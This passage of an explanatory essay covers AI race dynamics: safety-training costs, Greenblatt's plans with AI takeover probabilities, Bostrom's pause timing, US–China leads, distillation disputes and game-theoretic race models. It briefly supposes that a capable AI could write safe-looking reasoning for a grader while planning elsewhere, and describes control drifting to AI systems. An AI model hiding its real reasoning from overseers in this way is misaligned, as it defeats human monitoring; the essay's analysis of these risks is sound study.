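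He argued mostly from other kinds of engineering. NASA has produced almost faultless software for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line, and most of the cost of a rocket goes into stopping it from exploding. Engineers often can't tell in advance which part will fail, so they have to strengthen all of them. These comparisons make it hard to believe that safety will take almost no extra work. They are less helpful for estimating how large a lead a careful developer needs, because even a careless company would do some of this work to get its rocket into orbit. The lead has to cover only the work that the careless company would skip.

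### Reasons to expect a small one

Safety work can make a model more competitive. OpenAI used human feedback to train InstructGPT, a family of models, to follow instructions. Leike reports that people on average preferred a small InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The alignment tax was negative, since customers would have chosen the aligned model even if it had cost as much to run as GPT-3.

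InstructGPT was also fairly cheap to develop. Leike roughly guessed that it cost 5 to 20 percent as much as GPT-3, and he thought most of that cost didn't depend on the size of the model. Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took about nine months, but by 2022 OpenAI could produce a good model in three because it could reuse data and code.

But purely commercial companies do this work too, so it is weak evidence of how much time a careful company would lose by taking precautions that others would not. Leike also warned that the same methods would stop working once models did tasks that people struggle to judge. Developers would then need new methods, and might lose the time they had saved.

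More recent studies have measured how safety training affects reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, an open model that averaged 63.4 percent on three tests of mathematics and science and gave harmful answers to 60.4 percent of a set of harmful questions. They then trained it on 1,000 examples of refusals to such questions. Examples with long written reasoning cut harmful answers to 30.8 percent and the average test score to 56.3 percent. Short, blunt refusals cut harmful answers to 0.8 percent, but the test score fell to 32.5 percent, below the underlying model's score before it was trained to reason.

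The training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips. In this experiment, safety cost almost no time and a lot of performance.

The trade-off varied between models. A model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 lost only about one percentage point on a science test after training on the longer examples, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. Another model lost eight points and became no safer. Huang and colleagues trained the models to refuse after they had learned to reason. A company that mixed the two kinds of training might lose less.

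*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. Researchers have since found several ways to reduce it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that freezes the parts of a model most important for reasoning, and cites evidence that training on safety examples with shorter reasoning does less damage.

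In November 2026, Sun, Liu and colleagues reported in *SAVeR²* that they had eliminated the tax. Each step of training moves a model's internal settings in some direction. Suppose the step that would make the model safer is three paces east and one pace south, while the step that would improve its reasoning is due north. The pace south would undo some of the reasoning improvement, so their method drops it and keeps the three paces east. The method also chooses reasoning problems that conflict as little as possible with the safety training, so there is less to drop. It made models of very different sizes safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests, without weakening their general reasoning. But it takes more work to run, because the model has to answer each question several times while another model grades the answers.

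These results are evidence against the idea that a safe model must be stupid. But the experiments mostly test whether models help people who ask for something harmful, while Soares was worried about a system with harmful goals of its own. *SAVeR²* also rewards a model when a grader judges that its written reasoning is safe. His warning applies here because a capable system might learn to write safe reasoning and do its real planning elsewhere.

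Published safety methods that add little development time don't give careful developers an advantage, because everyone else can use them too. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* argues that such plans would reduce the need for developers to coordinate.

Companies publish much less about what testing and safeguards cost in money and weeks.

### How much time different kinds of support could buy

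In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025), Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, starts instead from how much governments and companies are willing to do, and asks how much time each level of support would leave for safety work.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What safety work gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
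| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. Both figures are his own judgements. He has a good record as a forecaster, though nobody has a record of forecasting AI takeovers. Mowshowitz notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) that Greenblatt came second out of 413 entries for his AI forecasts in 2025.

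The figures also reflect more than the effect of time. Under Plan A, the world has ten years, and governments take the danger seriously and spend heavily on safety. Ten years without any safety work would presumably be much less useful.

A careful company that wins the race without government help is following Plan C. If safety takes more than a year, as Soares estimated, the company wouldn't have enough time. Under Yudkowsky's formula, it would need only six extra months if a careless project could finish in a year, and some Plan C companies would have that long. Greenblatt expected such a company to work fast and then hand control of further AI development to its AI systems, perhaps in a "janky" way. He still thought that people should put most of their effort into Plans C and D, based on both how likely and how dangerous each situation was.

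*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* (2026) summarises a later version of Plan C, by Greenblatt and a colleague. The roadmap assumes a responsible leader with a lead of 1 to 12 months, but still describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome.

### When to spend the time

Nick Bostrom thinks a company with six months to spare for safety should save them until it has nearly built AGI, rather than use them now on models that aren't yet very dangerous.

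In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, but would have about 1,400 if superintelligence arrived safely and cured ageing. On those assumptions, launching it immediately gives them longer expected lives than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent.

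Waiting may be better still, because safety research reduces the risk. But people die in the meantime, so the best delay depends on how fast the research goes. For an initial risk of 20 percent, Bostrom's formula gives no delay if research removes 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, because waiting lowers the risk too little. The best delay is about eight months at 10 percent a year and about two and a half years at 50 percent. At 90 percent it falls to about 15 months, because most of the risk is soon gone.

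Bostrom then lets the speed of safety research vary over time. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it, alter it and use it to help with the research. He expects this to produce a "safety windfall", with very fast progress for some weeks or months and fairly fast progress for about another year. After that, progress slows because researchers have solved the easier problems. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some cases he would even speed up AGI development to reach the windfall sooner.

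Greenblatt's roadmap also recommends a late pause. The company would stop making its AI more capable once the AI could automate AI research and safety work, provided that it was aligned. The company would use most of its lead to check and improve that alignment, with the AI doing much of the work. It would save some of the lead because its systems would still need time to develop safe successors after they took over.

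Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, strongly objects to Bostrom's paper because it ignores future generations and doesn't discuss whether people would consent to the gamble. If he is right, the pause should be much longer, since the deaths that make Bostrom impatient would count for less compared with the loss of the whole future. But the windfall doesn't depend on whose interests count, so someone who cares mainly about future generations would still want researchers to do a great deal of safety work after they have the real system.

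However, a late pause would lengthen the dangerous interval that worried Yudkowsky. Bostrom accepts that systems close to AGI could make the world more dangerous by spreading biological weapons or provoking a war, and says this would be a reason to keep the pause short.

The lead may also shrink just when the company wants to use it. If AI triples the speed of rivals' research, they can do what used to be six months' work in two. The leader's safety research may have sped up just as much, so that the company can still do six months' worth of it in those two months. But some tasks don't speed up, such as watching how a system behaves over a long period or giving people time to understand what it has done.

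Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, points out a more basic limit in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). A company that uses its lead to work on safety has only as long as the lead lasts. That may be very little time if everyone else is racing too, even if they are racing to get a lead they can use for safety. Bostrom likes this kind of pause because it needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up, but he concedes that present leads are only a few months long.

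The company might also fail to stop. By then it would have spent years hurrying, its investors would be expecting their reward, and each week's delay would bring a rival closer. Its leaders could always tell themselves that the next model would be a better place to pause. The roadmap's guess is that companies will push capabilities past the sensible stopping point, and that control will pass to AI systems without anyone deciding on it, because people become too slow to follow what is happening. Bostrom says that safety tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

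This is a reason to do some safety work early, even if a month of research achieves more later. A company that has kept a fifth of its staff on safety for three years will still have the results if the race becomes close. If it has saved all the work for a six-month pause at the end, its leaders can cancel all of it with a single decision.

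## How long a lead lasts

A careful developer can spend only as much time on safety as its lead allows, so it needs to know how long that lead is. Estimates vary widely, partly because analysts measure different things.

### How analysts measure a lead

Most analysts measure a lead by taking the follower's best model and finding when the leader first had one as good. In April 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, builds the index from many tests and gives more credit for good results on those it estimates are harder. The first American model in Epoch's table to score that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, so by this measure Moonshot was five months behind.

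Three days after Kimi K2.6 appeared, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. The gap in points grew from about six to almost eight, but Moonshot was still five months behind, because the new model didn't change the date when Google had reached 151.6.

A leader deciding how long it can pause needs to know instead how long its rival will take to reach what the leader has now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), estimated both this and the current lag in July, just after Moonshot released the much larger Kimi K3. On the ECI, Kimi K3 fell between American models from February and March, so Chinese developers were 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. But if both countries' scores kept rising at the same rates, China would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April, until March 2027, a gap of 11 months.

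The second figure is closer to what a careful developer needs, but it relies on extending trend lines, which can quickly go wrong. In the same article, scaling01 found that Google had fallen behind Chinese companies on an Artificial Analysis index and that Google's trend didn't look good. By November, Google led Artificial Analysis's tests.

The measured lead also depends on the choice of tests. On Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. More than half of that index came from short coding problems and tasks a model carries out as an agent, both of which Kimi K3 was good at. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Artificial Analysis's *AI Trends* now includes a Progress Index that uses the same kind of statistics as the ECI.

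News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. According to The Next Web (2026), Stanford University found that the best Chinese model was 2.7 percent behind the best American one in March. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent in October and called that the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure was lower. These percentages come from different tests, and none of them shows how many months China would need to catch up.

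Release dates can also hide part of a lead. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. The company gave it to selected organisations in April and released a similar model, Fable 5, to everyone in June, so a comparison of public models in May would have missed it. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, put the American lead at under two months by release date, but at about six once Anthropic's private use of Mythos was counted. Scaling01 adds that American companies do more safety testing before they release a model, which could hide another month. A company that tests carefully may be further ahead than it looks, but its rivals may also be holding models back, so it can't assume that its lead is longer than release dates suggest.

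### The leads in 2026

| Leader and follower | Lead | Period and method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI over Google, Anthropic and Meta | 2 to 4 months | Public models to May 2026, ECI points converted into time |
| United States over China | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | 2023 to December 2025, ECI |
| United States over China | 4.4 to 5.3 months | July 2026, ECI |
| United States over China | 1.2 to 1.6 months | July 2026, Artificial Analysis |
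| Closed over open-weight models | 4 months on average | January to May 2026, ECI |

The first row is a rough calculation. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159.4 points, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. Epoch AI also found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, OpenAI was 2.3 months ahead of Google, 2.7 ahead of Anthropic and 3.6 ahead of Meta. The margins of error overlap, so even the order is uncertain. The order also changes if Anthropic's Mythos Preview is included, because Scaling01 estimated its score at 161, which would have put Anthropic about six weeks ahead of OpenAI.

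The leading American companies have stayed close since then. In July scaling01 found OpenAI and Anthropic on almost the same path on Artificial Analysis's index, and in November one point separated Google from Anthropic. A leading American company's closest competitor is therefore another American company. None of these leads reaches the six months that Yudkowsky's formula requires when a careless project needs one more year, let alone the longer leads that he and Soares wanted.

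The US lead over China is longer. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States.

The lag between closed and open-weight models shows how soon almost anyone can have a model close to the best. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports a lag of four months, compared with an average of three months in Epoch AI's October 2025 study. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, which summarises a talk about Artificial Analysis's data, gives a range of three to nine months since mid-2023. A new company can build on an open-weight model without doing any of the research behind it.

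### What shortens a lead

A leader's discoveries help its rivals even if it publishes few details. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies made their own within months, some with several times less computing power. Once rivals know that an idea works, they can invest in it with much less fear that it will fail.

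Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train a model with it. If that takes three months, the leader has three more months to move ahead. Leaders also copy followers, and Chinese companies make this easy by publishing much of their work.

Staff carry ideas when they change jobs. This probably does more to close gaps between American companies than to help China, since the American companies can afford to hire one another's researchers. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for prices. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions also stay there. That may be changing, as Stanford found that the movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, according to The Next Web.

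Theft could end a lead much faster. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, warned that Chinese companies could get models, training data and research secrets through hackers or insiders. A rival that stole a finished model would catch up immediately, though it would still need enough chips to run the model and enough skill to build the next one. The leader could therefore pull ahead again, but it couldn't count on having months to make its own copy safe before the rival used the stolen one.

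A richer rival can also catch up by running more experiments and training larger models. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, but OpenAI spent even more. Greater spending doesn't guarantee faster progress, though. Scaling01 found that Anthropic's ECI scores were rising by 18 points a year even excluding Mythos, compared with about 14 for OpenAI. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's, according to Stanford, yet China stayed within several months of the United States.

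### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A follower might send Claude a million difficult questions and train its own model on the worked answers. The follower then gets some of the benefit of Anthropic's research for the price of the answers.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (another name for Zhipu). It alleges that the companies had taken billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from these models since at least late 2024, and that they shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and sent questions through intermediaries to hide the source. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement"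 of the companies' strategy.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as groundless. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too. Even if true, that doesn't show how much Chinese companies gain from distillation, and neither does the advisory. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic, which had traced campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese laboratories, measured how much distillation contributed to China's AI industry as a whole.

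A developer at the American AI company Zyphra had argued in June, in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), that people exaggerate the effect of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. He explains that companies mostly use copied answers to give a model a start. The large improvements come later, when the model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its own successes. Copied answers help little at that stage because they aren't the model's own attempts. DeepSeek showed in its original R1 paper that a model could learn to reason this way with no copied reasoning, though less efficiently. If American companies cut off access, Chinese companies could pay human experts to write the examples, as American companies do. He adds that Zyphra itself distils from other models because doing so is much cheaper than hiring people.

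Epoch AI takes a position between these. It thinks distillation could let a company reach similar results with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. Distillation needs little text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into another model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But the copies are weaker, especially small ones. On a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a version distilled into a model of nearly the same working size scored 62.1, and a very small one scored 33.8.

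The evidence fits Epoch AI's view best. Distillation makes catching up cheaper and probably faster, but a company that learns only from the leader's answers will struggle to pass it. That is still bad for a careful leader, which needs its rival to stay well behind, not just second. It is also a problem for a company that funds its research by selling access to its models, because those sales help its rivals catch up.

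### What lengthens a lead

More chips let a company run more experiments and train larger models. China has trouble getting them because American export controls make it expensive to manufacture advanced chips in quantity. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years. Anthropic hopes that export controls and measures against distillation will give democracies "a commanding lead" by 2028. Such a lead wouldn't protect Anthropic from OpenAI or Google, which can buy the same chips and often buy more.

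Secrecy works against rivals in any country. A company can keep its best model for its own staff or a few trusted customers, which makes the model hard to distil. It can also publish less and restrict what each employee knows. Withholding the model costs revenue, and both approaches make it harder for outsiders to check the company's work. Toner warned senators that companies shouldn't use trade-secret protection as an excuse to withhold information from governments. She also thought some defences against distillation could backfire by making American companies less competitive or diverting resources from other threats.

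AI that helps with its developer's own research could eventually matter more than either. The company with the best model can use it to write code, design experiments and improve the next model, which then helps even more. If that happened fast enough, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in ability. In April, Epoch AI thought this effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and that it could widen the gap within a few years even if rivals' share of chips stayed the same.

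The evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research is mixed. In a mid-2026 note, METR argued that AI had plausibly more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers could do. But in May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's own evidence because its staff survey was small and people tend to be poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before AI could do all of the research. In Lambert's (2026) interview *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Denain, of Epoch AI, was most struck by OpenAI's report that its researchers' spending on its coding agent was doubling every month. He took this as a sign that they found the agent useful, but not as strong evidence that runaway progress was imminent. He said some of the growth might only reflect researchers switching from ChatGPT.

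Saving researchers a lot of time may not speed up progress by the same amount. A researcher who writes code twice as fast but still waits a week for chips to finish an experiment won't complete the project in half the time. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that there is good evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but less evidence about how much this will speed up AI development.

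Google DeepMind gave two different accounts, within two months, of how much AI was speeding up its progress. In October, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that the company had found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company credited its unusually strong Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and better organisation. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Both accounts could be true if AI is doing work that would otherwise have needed many more people, or if the effect grew during the autumn. Either way, Google DeepMind is automating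 its research, as its competitors Anthropic and OpenAI are.

That matters because automation lengthens a lead only if it helps the leader more than its rivals. Suppose a company is six months ahead when its AI doubles the speed of its research. If its rival's AI is just as useful, the lead shrinks to three months. If the rival's AI is weaker and makes the rival's research only 1.6 times as fast, the lead still drops at once to less than four months. The leader then pulls away, but it takes nine months to regain its six-month lead. These speeds are invented, and real ones would probably keep changing. A company could therefore be gaining a large technical advantage while having less time to use it. The rival may even be using the leader's AI, since the leader sells it.

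### Spending the lead

Suppose a leader is six months ahead and does enough safety work to slow its other research to 80 percent of full speed. After two years it has done 19.2 months' worth of that research, 4.8 months less than it would have done at full speed. If its rival's pace hasn't changed, 1.2 months of its lead remain. A three-month lead, which is closer to the gaps between the top American companies, would be gone after 15 months.

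The table shows what each lead becomes after two years if the rival's pace also changes, measured in months of research at the rival's original speed.

| Rival's pace | Leader starts 6 months ahead | Leader starts 3 months ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 1.2 months ahead | 1.8 months behind |
| 10 percent faster | 1.2 months behind | 4.2 months behind |
| 10 percent slower | 3.6 months ahead | 0.6 months ahead |

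A rival might speed up because it has raised more money or bought more chips. If the rival is 10 percent faster, a developer with a six-month lead falls behind after 20 months, and a developer with a three-month lead falls behind after ten.

A rival that depends on the leader might slow down when the leader does. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that people should ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what China achieves with its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning staff and the use of American models. If half of a rival's progress came from the leader, and that half slowed as much as the leader did, the rival's pace would fall by 10 percent, as in the last row. A leader that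 started three months ahead would then still be slightly ahead after two years. The half is a guess, and nobody has measured the real share. But a rival's dependence on the leader means that steps against distillation and theft could give a careful developer more time, even without speeding up its own work.

How far a pause sets a developer back also depends on which work it stops. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that delaying one large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the delay. Waiting 60 to 90 days before using each new AI model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three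 and a half to five months. If one American company did this alone, it could lose most of a lead like the one OpenAI had over Google in May. If all American companies had to wait, their lead over China would shrink, but none would fall behind the others as a result. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

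## Why more competitors can mean less care

A developer with a shrinking lead can stay ahead longer by doing less safety work, and its rivals can catch up sooner the same way. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of how much safety work developers might skip in such a race. Other researchers have since extended and disputed the model.

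### How the model works

Several teams are trying to build the first AGI. Each has a capability, *c*, which stands for its talent, money and equipment, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds AGI first. A team with a capability of 1.5 and complete safety scores 0.5, so it loses to a team with a capability of 1 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.7.

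The winner's safety is also the probability that its AGI works as intended. In this example, the winner's safety is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and a success is worth 1 to the winner. The losers value a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is their enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

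Each team's capability is a random number from 0 to a maximum, *μ*, with every value equally likely. If *μ* is 2, the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what any team could gain by dropping all its precautions. The larger *μ* is, the less dropping precautions helps a team.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own. In the easiest case, nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. They thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when AI groups knew how much money and knowledge they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

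With nothing to tell them apart, all *n* teams choose the same safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *es*, and the team gains *εes*/*μ*. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made its own AGI more dangerous for nothing. That costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

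*es*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If the answer is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

Adding teams reduces safety because it lowers the expected harm to each team from skimping on safety without lowering the benefit. A team in a crowded race will probably lose, so it worries less about the danger of its own AGI. With *μ* at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams choose complete safety. Three teams choose a safety level of 0.67, and four choose 0.5. Five choose 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster.

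### What the teams know

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', strong teams are more careful than weak ones, because they expect to win and so have more to lose by making their AGI dangerous. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a limit of 1. In a race between two teams with an enmity of 1, each team's safety is half its capability. The most capable team still wins, but if both teams are weak, the winner will have taken large risks.

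If all teams know each other's capability, only the gap between the top two, Δ, matters. The runner-up can pass the leader by setting its safety slightly more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s* and the enmity between teams is *e*, overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses a safety of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is large enough. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety of only 0.3.

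The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44.4% | 45.2% |

When capabilities are public, extra teams increase the risk because they shrink the lead. The average gap between the top two is *μ*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five. Information also increases the risk in every row, though later models cast doubt on this result. The increase is largest for two teams with high enmity, who would be completely safe if they knew nothing.

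Extra teams can also reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Then only weak teams cut corners, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that all of them are weak. With an enmity of 1 and *μ* at 10, the chance of disaster is about 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. But at this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two only when the risk with two is already below about 2.5 percent.

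### A careful team among ordinary ones

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but their equations also work for a team that cares only about avoiding a disaster. Such a team has an enmity of 0, because it would be just as happy to see a rival succeed as to succeed itself.

Suppose four ordinary teams race without any information, with *μ* at 2 and enmity at 1. Each chooses a safety of 0.5, so the risk is 50 percent. A fifth ordinary team would raise it to 60 percent. If the fifth team instead insists on complete safety, the others cut theirs only slightly, to 0.48. To win, the careful team has to beat the best of the other four by 0.52 in capability, about a quarter of the gap between the worst and best possible teams. It wins about 4 percent of the time, and the total risk stays at about 50 percent.

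The careful team might decide that it would do more good if it won more often. Given what the others do, its best choice is a safety of about 0.79, which raises its chance of winning to 8 percent. But the others respond to the stronger rival by cutting their safety to 0.46, and the total risk rises to 51 percent. That is slightly worse than if the careful team had stayed out, even though it had good motives and reasoned correctly.

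The safety-focused team does badly partly because it is no more capable than the others on average. A team that everyone knows to be far ahead can take every precaution, but at an enmity of 1 this requires a lead of 1, which is as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. When *μ* is 2, the leader is that far ahead in a quarter of races between two teams, but in only one in 32 races between five.

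A leader with a smaller lead may also do more good by losing. Suppose it is 0.3 ahead of its only rival. If it cuts its safety to 0.3 to stay in front, it wins and there is a 70 percent chance of disaster. If it insists on complete safety, the rival overtakes it by choosing a safety just under 0.7, and the chance of disaster is only about 30 percent. The rival doesn't need to cut any further, because the leader has stopped competing on safety. (With more teams, somebody else might undercut the rival.)

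### When any developer can cause the disaster

In this model only the winner can cause a disaster, but *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that any developer can. Each developer chooses how freely its AI may act. A freer AI competes better, but past some unknown point it causes a catastrophe for everyone, so the risk depends on the developer that gives its AI the most freedom.

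In that situation, a developer that restrains its AI more than the others do reduces its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens the restraints until it matches its rivals. Even if developers value winning very differently, they all end up with the same level of restraint, which depends on the one that most wants to win. Polborn gives the example of Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who recalled thinking that slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking a bomb that set off the oceans. In Polborn's model, a race between four developers as cautious as Compton and one gambler is as dangerous as a race between five gamblers.

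Polborn also gets the opposite result from Armstrong and colleagues on the number of competitors. Developers are least careful when there are two of them, and adding more makes everyone more careful, provided that nobody values winning more than they fear a catastrophe. If chances of winning are proportional to strength, a developer that makes its AI 1 percent stronger gains about 0.25 percentage points against one equal rival but only 0.16 against four, while a catastrophe would be just as bad for it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team in a crowded race could be careless because it would probably lose, and a loser's carelessness did no harm. In Polborn's model, a loser's AI can still kill the other developers and the loser itself.

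Polborn's assumption is closer to the present situation, in which several companies have powerful models and all of them will keep building no matter who reaches AGI first. But his reassuring result about the number of competitors depends on all of them facing the same single danger point. If each developer's system could fail in its own way, extra developers would add risk. Five systems that each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe carry a total risk of about 23 percent. A newcomer may also be more reckless than anyone already in the race, and the others then have to match its recklessness.

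### When developers can respond to one another

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once, but real companies can speed up or slow down after seeing what their rivals do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows as that gap widens.

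If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, restraint replaces racing as the equilibrium, and the leader goes somewhat beyond what the safety research supports, then pauses until the research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, so the firms may race simply because each expects the other to. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their newest systems can do, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival responds.

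Tan argues that danger doesn't deter racing at all. A catastrophe would harm every developer equally, so it cancels out when a developer compares moving first with letting a rival move first. That is plausible if the catastrophe is equally likely whoever moves first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, a leader that pauses lowers the risk until its rival catches up, so it has a selfish reason to pause. The argument for restraint is therefore strongest for a leader that is well ahead. A leader with four rivals a few weeks behind would lower the risk for only a few weeks by pausing, though their model has only one rival.

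In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), competing firms may release AI too early to get ahead, especially if their technologies are similar. But they may also wait so they can learn from the mistakes of whoever goes first.

### When safety helps a company compete

Safety work does not always slow a team down. OpenAI found with InstructGPT that alignment training can also make a model more appealing to customers. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build products on the same provider's AI model invest more in safety because they compete partly on it. But fierce competition also cuts their profits, which leaves less money for safety, and total safety investment can fall.

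The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses early commercial airlines to show how thin profits can hurt safety. The airlines had to pay for expensive aircraft and keep fares low, and some skimped on safety procedures. The report also says that companies have a reason to be careful, because an unsafe product can damage their reputation. It adds that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking.

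Customers are more likely to reward precautions they notice. A bank will pay more for a model that doesn't leak its clients' data. It has less reason to pay for six months of research into whether the developer's next model might deceive its makers. Precautions of that kind are the most likely to make a developer lose a race.

### Short races and long ones

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a different kind of model, in which developers copy the strategy of whoever is doing well. A safe developer pays for its precautions and works at normal speed. An unsafe one works *s* times as fast (here *s* stands for speed, not safety) but may have a setback and lose everything it has won. A developer's strategy can be to always play safe, to never play safe, or to start out safe and then do whatever its opponent did in the previous round.

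In a long race, developers get most of their payoff from what they earn along the way, and safe behaviour usually spreads. In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than those earnings, so speed matters most. With a 60 percent chance of a setback, unsafe developers take over in a short race, while safe and conditionally safe ones take over in a long race. Copying an unsafe rival doesn't help much in a short race, because the rival has usually won before the copying can hurt it.

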